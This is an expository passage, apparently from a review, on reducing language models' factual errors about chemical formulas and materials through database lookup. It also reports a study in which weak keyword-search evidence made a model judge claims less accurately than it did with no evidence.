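Polat and colleagues compared database lookup with self-correction. When a program gave the models the right formula for each failed claim, the error rate for stated chemical formulas fell from 22% to 4%, while revision without tools had almost no effect. The same databases supplied the corrections and the answer key, so the 4% is the error rate when the lookup finds the right entry. Most of the gain came from two models. Qwen3-235B's error rate fell from 46% to 1% and DeepSeek v4 Pro's from 20% to 2%, whereas GPT-5.5's was only 1% before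 correction.

Finding the right entry can be hard. A live search worked as well as the prepared facts for formulas. For crystals and formation energies, though, it found only about a fifth of the materials and tended to return the most stable form of a compound instead of the one in the question.

Poor evidence can make a model judge claims less accurately than it would with no evidence. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.8 judged 63 claims with the same prompt and different evidence. It judged 51 correctly with no evidence, 55 with evidence selected by human fact-checkers, and 24 with passages from a simple keyword search. On 55 claims about the climate, the figures were 38, 39 and 33. The samples are small, and Claude may have seen published verdicts on some of the claims in training, which would raise its score without evidence.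 Still, a developer who adds a search tool to correct a model's errors should test whether the model was more accurate without it.
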